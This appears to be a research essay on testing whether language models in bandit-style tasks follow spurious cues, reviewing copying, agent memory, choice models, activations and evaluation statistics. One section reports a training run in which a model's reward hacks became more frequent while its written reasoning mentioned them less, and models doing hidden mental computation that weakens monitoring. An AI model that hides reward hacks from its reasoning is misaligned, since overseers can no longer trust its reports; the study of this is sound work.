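The closer an example is to the query, the more a model tends to follow its label. *Z-ICL* (Lyu, Min and colleagues, 2022) reports this for sentiment classification with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. Replacing the labels in the prompt with random ones made little difference to accuracy when the examples were chosen at random, but lowered it considerably when they were the ones nearest the query.

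This comparison is close to the shuffled control for neighbours. It shows that models use the labels of similar examples much more than those of dissimilar ones, but wrong labels would also reduce the accuracy of a model that had learned a rule from the neighbours. Lyu and colleagues therefore included an example identical to the test text, sometimes with the wrong label. GPT-J gave that example's label 90.8% of the time when the label was right and 73.9% when it was wrong. For the larger GPT-NeoX, the figures were 94.2% and 81.7%.

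Part of the first figure comes from the model classifying the text correctly without copying. Suppose the model copies the identical example's label in a fraction c of cases and otherwise classifies the text independently, with accuracy a. It then gives the example's label in a fraction c + (1 − c)a of cases when that label is right, and c + (1 − c)(1 − a) when it is wrong. These two fractions add up to 1 + c, so c is about 65% for GPT-J and 76% for GPT-NeoX.

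In a bandit task, a model can reasonably follow a past round whose features are identical to the query's. That round is good evidence about the query, though noise limits how much one round can show. Following a past round becomes a problem when that round resembles the query only in ways that don't affect the reward.

*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a test in which copying the closest example and applying a rule give different answers. The prompt defines word endings for size and number and shows three of the four combinations on made-up words. For instance, "or" means big, "um" means one and "nak" means many, so one big "zud" is "zud-or-um". The model must then form the word for many big "wugs". The rule gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the ending of the closest example gives "wug-or-um".

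Of 17 models, six strongly preferred the copied answer, eight strongly preferred the correct one and three were in between. Size didn't explain the difference, since the 12-billion-parameter Pythia copied while a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters applied the rule. When Yang and colleagues removed the closest example from the prompt, the preference for the copied answer specifically weakened. Deleting unrelated lines had little effect. An experimenter could do the same in a bandit prompt by removing only the closest round. If the model's choice then changes even though the remaining rounds still support the same rule, the model was probably relying on that round.

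*In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) tests models on labelled pictures and measures their copy rate, the share of answers that repeat the label of the most recent example. For a bandit, the equivalent is the share of choices that match the best arm of the most similar past round. This share should be measured on queries where the intended rule picks a different arm, so that copying can be distinguished from following the rule. The most similar round should also appear at different places in the list, so that copying it can be distinguished from copying the last round.

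Showing only similar examples may also encourage copying if a model trains on such prompts. In *Contrast Matters* (2026), models trained with similar examples in the prompt copied more blindly than models trained with contrasting ones. Training changed the models' weights, so this is only indirect evidence about a model whose weights are fixed. Contrasting rounds are useful in a bandit prompt regardless, because without them the history doesn't show which features matter.

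### Agents that repeat what they retrieve

Many language-model agents now keep a memory of past tasks and retrieve the most similar ones before they act. This is k-nearest selection, except that the memory usually contains the agent's own earlier actions.

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three such agents: one answered questions about health records, one planned a car's path and one identified attacks on a network. The more similar a retrieved task was to the current one, the more similar the agent's output was to the stored output. The researchers call this experience-following. The correlation alone doesn't show that the agents copied the stored outputs, because similar tasks often have similar right answers.

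Their comparison of stored errors is stronger evidence. For the driving agent, they kept the same retrieved tasks but replaced the stored outputs with correct ones, and performance differed almost immediately. Performance also depended on which outputs the agents stored. The driving agent succeeded on 32.5% of cases when it stored every output, 40.5% with a fixed memory of correct examples, and 50.9% when it stored only outputs that had passed a check against the right answer. An agent that stores its mistakes can retrieve and repeat them, then store the new mistakes too.

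The same thing could happen in an online bandit run with distance-based selection. If the model presses blue under a red lamp and the prompt for the next red lamp contains mostly red-lamp rounds, much of the history will be its own presses of blue. Kwon and colleagues found that a model tends to repeat past attempts in its prompt even when their rewards are low.

Even memories of successful actions can mislead an agent. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, tested agents on 134 tasks in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. Qwen2.5-14B completed 72.4% of the tasks without retrieved memories, but 20.1% when the prompt included ten relevant, successful past runs. Those runs used an older format for some commands that the game no longer accepted.

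To find out whether the length of the prompt was to blame, Li and colleagues varied the length and the commands separately:

| Commands in the past runs | Full length | Cut to about 2,000 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Old format | 20.1% | 23.1% |
| Updated format | 82.1% | 70.9% |

Shortening the prompt barely raised success with the old commands and lowered it with the updated ones. Updating the commands changed only 19 of 877 lines but raised success by 62 percentage points with the full-length prompt. The agent had evidently been following the retrieved actions closely enough to repeat commands that no longer worked. Success fell less for the larger Qwen2.5-72B, from 87.3% to 69.4%, and GPT-5.4-mini fell from 78.4% to 59.7%.

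This design would work well for bandits, where it is just as easy to confuse the effect of a shorter history with that of a better one. An experimenter could run the same queries with a short and a long history of similar rounds, and with a short and a long history of random rounds.

Coding agents have similar trouble with their memories. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) tested agents with five memory systems on 76 programming tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. After inspection of the failed runs, it attributed 115 failures to the retrieved memories. Typically, the agent had found the right files but applied an old solution without checking that it suited the new task. These attributions depend on human judgement, but the tasks were clearly within the agent's ability.

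## What can internal activations, stated reasoning and fitted choice models add?

Editing a prompt usually tests one cue at a time. An experimenter can also fit a statistical model to many choices at once, examine the language model's internal activations, or read the explanation it writes. These methods can reveal cues nobody thought to edit, but the experimenter still needs conflict cases.

### A logistic model of choice

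Suppose a language model has answered many queries in the two-button task. The experimenter can describe its choices by

log [P(blue) / P(green)] = β_V · V + β_L · L + β_R · R + β_P · P + c.

- V is blue's average reward for the query's number, minus green's.
- L is 1 under a red lamp and −1 under a white one.
- R is 1 if the model's last choice was blue and −1 if it was green.
- P is 1 if the prompt lists blue first and −1 if it lists green first.

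The constant c covers any other preference for blue, such as a preference for the word itself. Logistic regression finds the weights that make the observed choices most probable.

The mixed model described earlier mostly follows the number but sometimes follows the lamp. If position and the last choice have no effect, the fit gives β_V = 3.37, β_L = 0.92 and c = 0. Changing the lamp from white to red then multiplies the odds of it choosing blue by e^(2 × 0.92), or about 6.3, whatever the number is.

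The ratio of two weights is easier to interpret than either weight alone. Here β_L / β_V is 0.27, so a red lamp counts as much as a 0.27 advantage in blue's average reward. If the model answers in one word without reasoning, raising the sampling temperature, which makes answers more random, shrinks both weights by the same factor and leaves the ratio unchanged.

The earlier description of this model, as switching at random between the two cues, fits its choices equally well. A smaller gap between the buttons would separate the two descriptions. The table shows how often each predicts blue if the buttons pay with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.8 and 0.2:

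| Query | Original gap, either description | Smaller gap, model weighs value against lamp | Smaller gap, model switches between rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, red | 95% | 83% | 95% |
| High, white | 75% | 44% | 75% |
| Low, red | 25% | 56% | 25% |
| Low, white | 5% | 17% | 5% |

A model that weighs the cues would choose the worse button in most conflict cases once the gap fell to 0.2, because the lamp is worth 0.27.

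### When the weights cannot be separated

If lamp and number agree in every query, V always equals 0.6 · L, and the choices depend only on the total 0.6 · β_V + β_L. A total of 2.94 could come from a value weight of 4.9 and no lamp weight, or from a lamp weight of 2.94 and no value weight, and no number of such queries could distinguish the two.

When the number and lamp agree 90% of the time, their correlation is 0.8. By the usual rule for linear regression, the experimenter then needs about 2.8 times as many queries (1 / (1 − 0.8²)) to get the same precision as when all four combinations are equally common.

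Repetition causes a similar problem in online runs. A model that has learned that blue is better will keep pressing blue, so V and R are correlated. A fixed history that marks no arm as the model's own choice removes R.

If the model follows the number every time, a larger β_V always fits better, so β_V has no finite estimate. When the experimenter can obtain the probability of each answer, as Kwon and colleagues did for past attempts, it is better to fit those probabilities than the choices.

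A fitted model also can't give weight to a cue it leaves out. In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) showed Llama 3 8B pairs of numbers, each with one of two made-up labels. When the labels in the prompt strictly alternated, Llama gave every query the same label, even for pairs it had just seen with the other label. A logistic model containing only the two numbers would correctly give them almost no weight, but it wouldn't reveal the alternation. Longer patterns, such as one that repeated after eight labels, had little or no effect.

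### Relative value in older models

Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, used fitted choice models to study an unusual cue: whether an option had paid more than the one paired with it. They gave five bandit tasks to four language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. In one task, eight slot machines came in fixed pairs, with average rewards of $15 and $18, $21 and $24, $27 and $30, and $33 and $36. The language models saw both machines' rewards after every choice. In a final test without feedback, they also chose between machines from different pairs.

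The $18 machine usually paid more than its partner, and the $21 machine usually paid less. A model that had learned only which machine in each pair was better would therefore prefer the $18 machine to the $21 one. Hayes and colleagues wrote the subjective value of a reward as

v = (1 − ω) · absolute value + ω · relative value.

The absolute value is the reward's position between the lowest and highest rewards seen so far. The relative value compares the reward only with the other reward in the same round, so with two machines it is 1 for the higher reward and 0 for the lower. By a rough calculation, an ω of 0.10 is enough to make the $18 machine look better than the $21 one, and an ω of 0.26 makes it look about as good as the $27 one.

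Across tasks and models, ω averaged 0.13 with a plain prompt and 0.26 with a prompt that explicitly compared the rewards in each round. The comparisons raised training accuracy from 74.6% to 81.5% but lowered final test accuracy from 77.1% to 73.4%, so testing only the original pairs would have made the comparisons seem helpful.

The fits also included a preference for the option that the prompt listed first. Its average weight was 1.18, enough to make the model choose the first of two equally good options about 76% of the time. But the average weight on value during training was about 20, so this preference could outweigh value differences of only up to about 6% of the reward range.

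It was harder to rule out that the bias came from repeating earlier choices. Hayes and colleagues also fitted a version without relative value but with two learning rates, which set how far a reward moves the estimate. One rate applied to results that confirmed a choice and the other to results that contradicted it. This version reproduced part of the bias, probably because a learner like this tends to repeat its earlier choices, which mostly favoured the better machine in each pair. Versions with relative value fitted best more often in four of the five tasks, so repetition probably isn't the whole explanation.

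### Separating belief from habit

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) fitted a choice model to people and to newer language models. Each player had four buttons. One showed red 90% of the time, while the others showed red or green equally often. After 2 to 15 presses, the player had to name the unusual button. The presses earned nothing, so this isn't a standard bandit task, but the analysis would work for one.

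Their model resembles the logistic one above but uses accumulated evidence in place of value. Its gain sets how strongly the evidence affects choices, and its memory weight can make early or recent evidence count for more. It also has weights for particular buttons and for repeating the last press.

In one experiment, up to three buttons were unavailable in each round, to separate belief from repetition. When its favourite is unavailable, a player that uses the evidence should press the most probable of the remaining buttons, while a player that only repeats itself has no reason to prefer that one. An experimenter could do the same in any bandit task with three or more arms.

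People named the right button in about 61% of games, similar to the best language models, while an ideal player would do so in 67.8%. Letting models reason for longer reduced their loss from misusing the evidence by an average of 10.9 percentage points, but reduced their loss from pressing uninformative buttons by only 3.0. Longer reasoning usually made memory more accurate, raised the gain on the final choice and reduced repetition. It removed only part of the preference for particular buttons, so a model that reasons well about the evidence may still favor some buttons.

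Guiomar and colleagues checked their method by simulating players with known weights and confirming that the fit recovered them. This check is worth copying because it shows, before anyone pays to run a language model, whether the chosen queries can separate the weights. They also warn that the memory weight is unreliable for players that choose almost at random. If the gain is close to zero, evidence barely affects the choices, so nearly any memory weight fits equally well.

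### Looking for a prediction error inside the model

A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list layer by layer. Llama 3 70B, for example, has 80 layers, each with 8,192 numbers per token. Single numbers rarely have a clear meaning, so researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rewrites the list as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. These features are often easier to interpret than the original numbers.

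Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for features that match temporal-difference errors. Such an error is the difference between how well an action turned out and how well the learner expected it to turn out:

δ = r + γ · (best expected value after the action) − (expected value of the action),

where r is the reward and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. A choice in an ordinary bandit doesn't affect later rounds, so the error is simply the reward minus the expected reward. If a learner expects 0.6 from a button and receives 1, the error is 0.4, and the learner raises its estimate.

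In one of three tasks, Llama 3 70B chose left or right twice per episode, and only the second choice could earn a reward. After seven episodes of random choices, it often learned the best sequence. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that updates its estimates using temporal-difference errors, described the model's choices better than a rule based only on immediate rewards, and far better than a rule that repeated frequent actions.

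One feature in layer 34 had a correlation of 0.58 with the error that Q-learning would have computed. When Demircan and colleagues set this feature to zero, Llama did significantly worse and its choices became less like those of Q-learning. Setting the least correlated feature in the same layer to zero didn't make its choices less like those of Q-learning. That control may be a little too weak, because the least correlated feature could be one that is rarely active. A feature that is as active as the first but unrelated to the error would be a stricter comparison.

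In another task, Llama had to predict the moves of a separate Q-learning agent on a five-by-five grid. It predicted the same moves better when the prompt contained the true rewards than when it contained random ones, so it wasn't only continuing a sequence of moves. Switching off four features that matched the agent's errors clearly worsened the predictions, while switching off four unrelated ones had little effect.

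In the last task, which had no rewards, Llama predicted the next place on a random walk through a network from the names of the places already visited. Switching off the best-matching feature lowered its accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. Error signals of this kind can therefore also help a model learn how a sequence is structured.

These interventions are good evidence that Llama used something like a prediction error. But Demircan and colleagues studied only one model and trained separate autoencoders for each task. They also didn't trace how the model computes the signal.

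A prediction error doesn't show which input the expectation came from. In the two-button example, suppose the number is high, the lamp is white and blue pays 1. A learner that follows the number expected 0.8, so its error is 0.2. One that follows the lamp expected 0.26, so its error is 0.74. Under a red lamp, the errors would be 0.2 and 0.26. Across ordinary rounds, the two learners' errors for blue have a correlation of 0.91, so an internal feature that matches one will usually match the other. An experimenter would have to use conflict rounds to tell which error the feature matches.

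### Why decoding a signal is weaker evidence than changing it

Decoding means training a simple predictor to recover some piece of information from a model's activations. The lamp's colour should be easy to decode because the word "red" or "white" is in the prompt. Successful decoding would show that the activations contain the colour, but the model might not use it.

Confavreux and colleagues found that models learning from examples in the prompt kept varied, detailed representations of the inputs through all layers, whereas fine-tuning on the same examples made the representations collapse towards the two labels. A model that learns from a prompt could therefore ignore the lamp completely when choosing, while its activations still contain the lamp's colour.

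Hayes and colleagues also examined activations in Gemma 7B. With the plain prompt, 19% of the units in the last hidden layer tracked differences in absolute value and 3% tracked differences in relative value. With explicit comparisons, 2% tracked absolute value differences and 72% tracked relative ones. This change is consistent with the model's choices, but Hayes and colleagues didn't alter these activations to see whether the choices would change.

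Decoding can also identify the wrong quantity. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a three-layer transformer to find rewards in new environments from a record of past moves. In a grid, they could accurately decode the value of each position, but the decoding was more accurate when they defined value by straight-line distance to the goal instead of by the moves available. The transformer seemed to represent the layout of the grid and the direction of the goal, rather than values learned in the standard way.

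They also blocked the transformer's access to parts of its record. It still made correct decisions when it couldn't look up the positions between its current location and the goal, so it wasn't tracing a path at decision time. It had already stored useful intermediate results with its records of past moves. A language model could similarly summarise the lamp or the number while reading the history, in which case blocking access to the original rounds at the query might have little effect.

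Guiomar and colleagues decoded choices from the activations of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Their decoder worked well whether the model reasoned briefly or at length (R² above 0.8), but it failed when they trained it on one condition and tested it on the other. They used activations from the last five tokens of the model's written reasoning, by which point the model may already have chosen a button. In one example game, the activations moved towards the newly favoured button under long reasoning and stayed near the old one under short reasoning. They describe this evidence as correlational.

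An experimenter could test whether a decoded lamp signal affects the choice by replacing it with the signal from a prompt that differs only in lamp colour. If the number signal is unchanged but the model presses the other button, the lamp signal affects the choice. If the choice stays the same, the result is less clear, because the model may carry the same information elsewhere. In their network task, Demircan and colleagues switched off a feature matching the error at one layer, but such features reappeared soon after that layer.

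When the suspected cue is a lamp described in the prompt, changing the word is easier than intervening on activations. Interventions on activations are more useful for quantities that no single word contains, such as the model's estimate of blue's average reward. If lowering that estimate makes the model press green, while equally large changes to unrelated signals do not, the model uses the estimate to choose. These experiments require access to activations, which developers of closed models rarely give to outsiders.

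### Do models mention the cues they use?

Asking the model why it pressed blue is simple and sometimes useful. In *Semantic Bandits*, Gemini gave the cold climate as its reason for rejecting the tank top. But models also use shortcuts that they don't mention, and training can make this more common.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). A reward hack gets a high score without doing the task as intended, and it is silent if the model's reasoning doesn't mention it. The share of the model's reward hacks that were silent rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. Language associated with hacking became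 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent.

If those signs reflect the number of hacks, silent hacks became about four times as common. In a comparable run without the penalty on written reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's explanation that the penalty caused the drop. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often current models hide a cue. They do show that a model can use shortcuts more often while mentioning them less.

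A model may also be able to choose without writing out its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models easier to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take strong students about 40 minutes without writing out any working, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Comparing two buttons over ten rounds is far easier, so such a model could do it entirely without written reasoning.

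### Reading an explanation of a bandit choice

Suppose a model presses blue after a low number under a red lamp, and writes that blue "has paid more often overall". The experimenter can repeat the query with a white lamp. If the model now presses green and writes that green has done better after low numbers, the lamp has probably changed the choice, although neither explanation mentions it. A few repetitions of each query would rule out ordinary randomness. The table compares the possible results:

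| When only the lamp changes | Explanation gives the lamp as a reason | Explanation gives only the number or rewards |
|---|---|---|
| The choice changes | The model follows the lamp and discloses it | The model follows the lamp, and the explanation is incomplete |
| The choice stays the same | The explanation is probably wrong about this choice | The explanation fits the intended rule |

An explanation that leaves out the lamp is weak evidence that the model ignored it. If the omission rate at the end of Google's run applied here, a model that followed the lamp would fail to mention it 36% of the time. Even if a model that ignored the lamp never mentioned it, one explanation that leaves out the lamp would favour the view that the model followed the number by less than 3 to 1. Conflict cases with new histories keep adding evidence, but more explanations might add very little, because a model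 that tends not to mention lamps will leave them out each time.

If the model explains itself after choosing, the explanation cannot have influenced the choice. If it reasons first, the reasoning may change how it chooses, as it did in Guiomar and colleagues' task. The explanation then applies to choices the model makes after reasoning, and the same model may still follow the spurious cue when it has to answer immediately.

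An experimenter who can edit the written reasoning can test whether the choice depends on it. In a conflict case, the experimenter could change "green paid more often after low numbers" to "blue paid more often after low numbers" and let the model continue. If the model still presses green without correcting the statement, that sentence probably didn't determine its choice. If it switches to blue, the written comparison affects the choice, but the lamp may still have influenced which comparison the model originally wrote.

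## How should the tests be combined, and how many trials do they need?

An experimenter should run the tests in order and on the same histories, because most of the results are hard to interpret alone. For example, if a model can't find the better button even without a lamp, then choosing the wrong button in a conflict case is weak evidence that it follows the lamp.

### A protocol for the lamp example

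The experimenter can start with 100 histories of 100 rounds. Each history shows both buttons' rewards in every round and marks none as the model's choice. The lamp agrees with the number in 90 rounds. In the other ten, the conflict rounds, five have a high number and a white lamp, and five have a low number and a red lamp. The conflict rounds favour the number in about 99.7% of histories, and the experimenter can redraw the histories where they don't. The order of the buttons should vary between histories but stay the same across conditions.

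1. Delete the lamp from the history and the query, then ask about a high number and a low number. If the model does badly, give it the averages or a code interpreter. An improvement would point to trouble with the calculation.
2. Put the lamp back and ask about all four combinations of number and lamp in separate prompts. Score the two kinds of conflict case separately.
3. Exchange the two buttons' rewards in every past round and repeat the queries. A model that learns from rewards should reverse its choices.
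4. Shuffle the lamps among the past rounds. In another copy, rename the colours, and in a third, replace the lamp with filler such as "door: shut" to control for prompt length.
5. Show only the past rounds with the same lamp colour as the query, where counting rewards gives the wrong button in conflict cases. Compare this with a random sample of the same size, and with a simple count of rewards that uses no model. This step matters most if the finished system will shorten its history.

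The test also needs checking. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts an earlier method that compared two samples from the same model and included conditions with a known effect. Here, the experimenter can send identical prompts twice to measure how often the model's choice changes. The experimenter can also tell the model to choose by the lamp, which should produce a large lamp effect. If it doesn't, the prompts or the scoring are probably at fault.

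The table gives the share of better buttons in steps 1, 2 and 4, and the effect of exchanging the rewards in step 3:

| Without the lamp | Conflict cases | Conflict cases, past lamps shuffled | Rewards exchanged | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 100% | Near 100% | Near 100% | Choices reverse | Follows the number |
| Near 100% | Near 0% | Near 100% | Choices reverse | Follows the lamp, having learned it from the history |
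| Near 100% | Near 0% | Near 0% | Choices stay the same | Follows the lamp because of an earlier association |
| Near 100% | In between, or different for the two kinds | The same or higher | Some choices reverse | Mixes number and lamp |
| About 80% | About 80% | About 80% | Most choices reverse | May be copying one similar round |
| Near 50% | Near 50% | Near 50% | Varies | Cannot do the task in this form |
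| Scores compatible with more than one row | | | | Undecided |

A model that scores near 50% without the lamp and near 0% in conflict cases is following the lamp and can't use the number.

The 80% for copying comes from the noise in the rewards. In 64% of rounds only the better button pays, and in 32% the buttons tie, so a model that copies the winner of one round and guesses after a tie is right 80% of the time. A model that follows the number but makes a mistake in one choice out of five gets the same scores. To tell the two apart, the experimenter can take histories where only one button paid in the most similar round and swap the two buttons' rewards in that round alone. The choice should usually reverse if the model copies that round, but rarely if it uses the whole history.

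### How precise is a score?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set. If a model presses blue in a share p of n independent trials, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

This margin is largest when p is one half. The table also gives the range of true rates that remain plausible if the model picks the better button every time:

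| Trials | Margin at a rate of 50% | 95% interval after a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±31 points | 72% to 100% |
| 100 | ±10 points | 96% to 100% |
| 400 | ±5 points | 99% to 100% |

The last column uses the Wilson interval because the formula above gives a perfect score a margin of zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests. In its simulations with 100 trials, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

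Ten trials are enough to distinguish a model that always follows the number from one that always follows the lamp, but far too few to measure how often a model follows each if it sometimes follows one and sometimes the other. The ten runs per condition in *Semantic Bandits* could likewise establish only large effects.

### Why every condition should use the same histories

Some histories are harder than others, for example because their rewards happened to be misleading. Using the same histories in every condition cancels much of the noise that this variation would otherwise add to the comparison.

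Suppose a model presses blue on 50 of 100 histories when the query has a white lamp and on 60 when it has a red one. If these were separate sets of histories, the difference of 10 points would have a margin of about 14, so it could easily be chance. Now suppose the histories were the same, and the red lamp changed the choice to blue on 12 of them and to green on 2. The difference is still 10 points, but its margin is only 7:

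1.96 × √((0.12 + 0.02 − 0.10²) / 100) ≈ 0.07.

Pairing also reduces the number of trials needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points, the experimenter needs about 390 histories per condition if each condition uses different histories and the rates are near one half. If the conditions share histories and 20% of the choices differ between conditions, about 150 histories are enough.

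### Why repeated answers are not new trials

Asking about 20 histories 20 times each gives a less precise estimate than asking about 400 histories once each. Miller works through a case in which a question's chance of success is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the chance of pressing blue varies this way across histories, the margin of error is about 13 points with 20 histories and 5 points with 400. With only 20 histories, even unlimited repeats would leave the margin at nearly 13 points.

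Repeats are more useful when the experimenter compares conditions on shared histories, because pairing removes much of the variation between histories. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that randomness in the answers was usually the larger source of noise in paired comparisons. On a set of 164 programming problems, pairing reduced the smallest significant difference between two typical models from 11 points to 8. Averaging several answers per problem as well reduced it to between 2 and 4 points.

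The four queries about one history are not independent either, so the experimenter should first calculate the lamp's effect for each history, then average over histories and base the margin on how much the effect varies between them. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test with several questions per passage.

Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce noise, because this can change the behaviour being measured. A model that would press blue 60% of the time after a given history may always press blue at a lower temperature. If the model answers without reasoning and its answer probabilities are available, using them directly removes the sampling noise without changing the behaviour.

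### When can a control show no effect?

A model passes the test only if the lamp has almost no effect on its choices. A non-significant difference doesn't show this, because a small experiment will often miss a real effect. For instance, Harris and Slivkins report that temperature did not significantly affect performance in their puzzles, but we can't tell from that result alone how large an effect their tests could have missed.

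*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains how to test for the absence of a meaningful effect. The experimenter sets bounds in advance within which an effect is too small to matter, then runs two one-sided tests to rule out effects beyond either bound. For both tests to succeed at the usual 5% level, the 90% confidence interval must lie inside the bounds. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) recommends justifying the bounds by the practical consequences of an effect.

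For the lamp, the bounds could be ±5 points. If the lamp determined 5% of the choices and indicated a different choice from the number in half of future rounds, the model would lose an average of 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.015 of reward per round. An experimenter who cannot accept that loss needs narrower bounds.

Suppose the number is low, and switching the lamp from white to red changes the choice from green to blue on 10 of 100 histories and from blue to green on 10 others. The average effect is exactly zero, but the 90% interval is

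0 ± 1.645 × √(0.20 / 100), or −7.4 to 7.4 points.

This interval doesn't fit inside ±5 points, so the result is undecided. With 400 histories and the same proportions, the interval is −3.7 to 3.7 points and the test succeeds. The experimenter should then repeat the test for high numbers.

If the true effect is zero, the number of histories needed for an 80% chance of success is approximately

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × d / m²,

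where d is the share of histories on which the two choices differ and m is the bound.

| Choices that differ | Bounds of ±10 points | Bounds of ±5 points | Bounds of ±2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86 | 343 | 2,141 |
| 20% | 172 | 686 | 4,282 |

The first 100 histories can serve as a pilot to estimate d. Using about 700 histories for the lamp queries, with each history in all four combinations, gives 2,800 prompts. The other steps are mostly meant to detect large changes, so 100 histories should be enough for them.

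Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, applies the same kind of test to language models but uses 0.84 instead of 1.282 in the formula. With that value, the test has only about a 60% chance of success when the true effect is zero, not the stated 80%, so Singh's sample sizes are too small.

Singh's results also show that an average can hide changes. Two compressed versions of one Qwen model differed by only 0.58 points on 1,000 maths problems, yet 9.1% of the answers were right only in one version and 8.5% were right only in the other. In the lamp example, the 20% of choices that changed could be ordinary randomness, since a model that makes random mistakes 10% of the time would give different answers to identical prompts 18% of the time. If identical prompts gave different answers only 4% of the time, the lamp would be affecting choices in both directions, even with an average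 effect of zero.

An effect can also be statistically significant yet small enough to pass an equivalence test. *NOLLI* (2026) compared models on English and Korean versions of puzzles. Four models showed significant differences of up to 4.8 points, but all were equivalent within bounds of ±10. The same differences might have failed with narrower bounds, so researchers should choose the bounds before they see the results.

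### Does the result survive a different prompt?

Testing many histories makes the result precise for one prompt, but a small change in format may change it. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only details such as spacing, separators and capital letters. Across ten formats per task, the median gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points. In the most extreme case, LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy varied by 76 points.

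Some of this sensitivity may come from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested a Gemma 2 model on science questions with 12 prompt templates. Under rigid scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged the answers, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) also found that differences in accuracy depended strongly on whether a program could read the answers. A bandit experiment should therefore count unreadable answers separately instead of scoring them as wrong choices.

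The separator between past rounds deserves particular attention. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character between the examples in a prompt. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, varied by 18 to 29 points in three small open models. GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 33% with a question mark to 79% with an @ sign. Naming the separator in the prompt made the models more robust.

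Newer models may be less sensitive to prompt changes, but the evidence is mixed. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found less sensitivity in larger models within a series, whereas Su and colleagues saw no such improvement between two sizes of Llama. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), scores for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 were equivalent within ±2 points in all nine prompt comparisons on 1,037 law-school admission questions. However, both models scored about 98%, which left little room for variation.

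A frontier model's choices varied more in *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), which used auctions where the price rises until bidders drop out. Claude Sonnet 5 dropped out at prices that differed from its assigned value by an average of 2.12 under one wording and 0.49 under another. The first wording presented the bidders' values as related, so it may have changed the model's understanding of the problem as well as the phrasing.

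More histories cannot remove the uncertainty about wording. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, separates the two sources of error. In simplified form, the variance of an average is

(variance between histories) / N + (variance between wordings) / V,

for N histories and V wordings. If the lamp's effect varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 5 points, a test with one wording has a margin of at least 10 points for prompts in general. Ten wordings would reduce this to about 3. Wording may matter much less than that, since Messing found accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3% for four versions of an MMLU prompt, but a pilot is needed to find out.

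It is better to divide 700 histories among ten prompt wordings than to use one wording for all of them. Each history should keep the same wording in every condition so that the comparisons remain paired. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends publishing the exact template, the sampling settings, the number of prompt versions and how their results were combined.

### What a pass means for a deployed agent

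A pass means that the tested model, with the tested settings, used the relevant feature and that the lamp's effect was probably within the chosen bounds. If a company wants an agent to learn from logged outcomes, such as which offers customers accepted, a pass is a good reason to trust the model with similar histories and queries, but it doesn't guarantee perfect choices. Even 100 correct choices in 100 conflict cases are compatible with a true error rate of nearly 4%.

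The company needs to test the model again whenever it changes the model version, the reasoning settings or the way the history is shortened. It can reuse the histories and compare individual choices before and after the change. It also needs to test other plausible cues, because a transformer that had learned to ignore one background signal in bird pictures still followed another.

Logs can be misleading in ways that the protocol doesn't cover. The test histories show both buttons' rewards, while a log normally contains only the chosen option's reward, so the company should repeat the test with histories that show only the chosen button's reward.

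The log may also omit something that influenced past choices. Suppose a human operator could see the number and always pressed the better button, but the log recorded only the lamp, the button and the reward. In the log, each button would then succeed 80% of the time under either lamp colour. An agent that learned from this log would have no reason to follow the lamp, so it would earn about 0.50 per round instead of 0.74. This mistake comes from the log, so even a model that passed every test could make it.

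Choosing an option at random in a small share of rounds, where that is safe, would help reveal such problems and provide some evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's earlier choices. If 2% of 10,000 rounds are random and 10% are conflict cases, the company gets about 20 random conflict rounds. That is enough to notice an agent that always follows the lamp, but not one that follows it occasionally.

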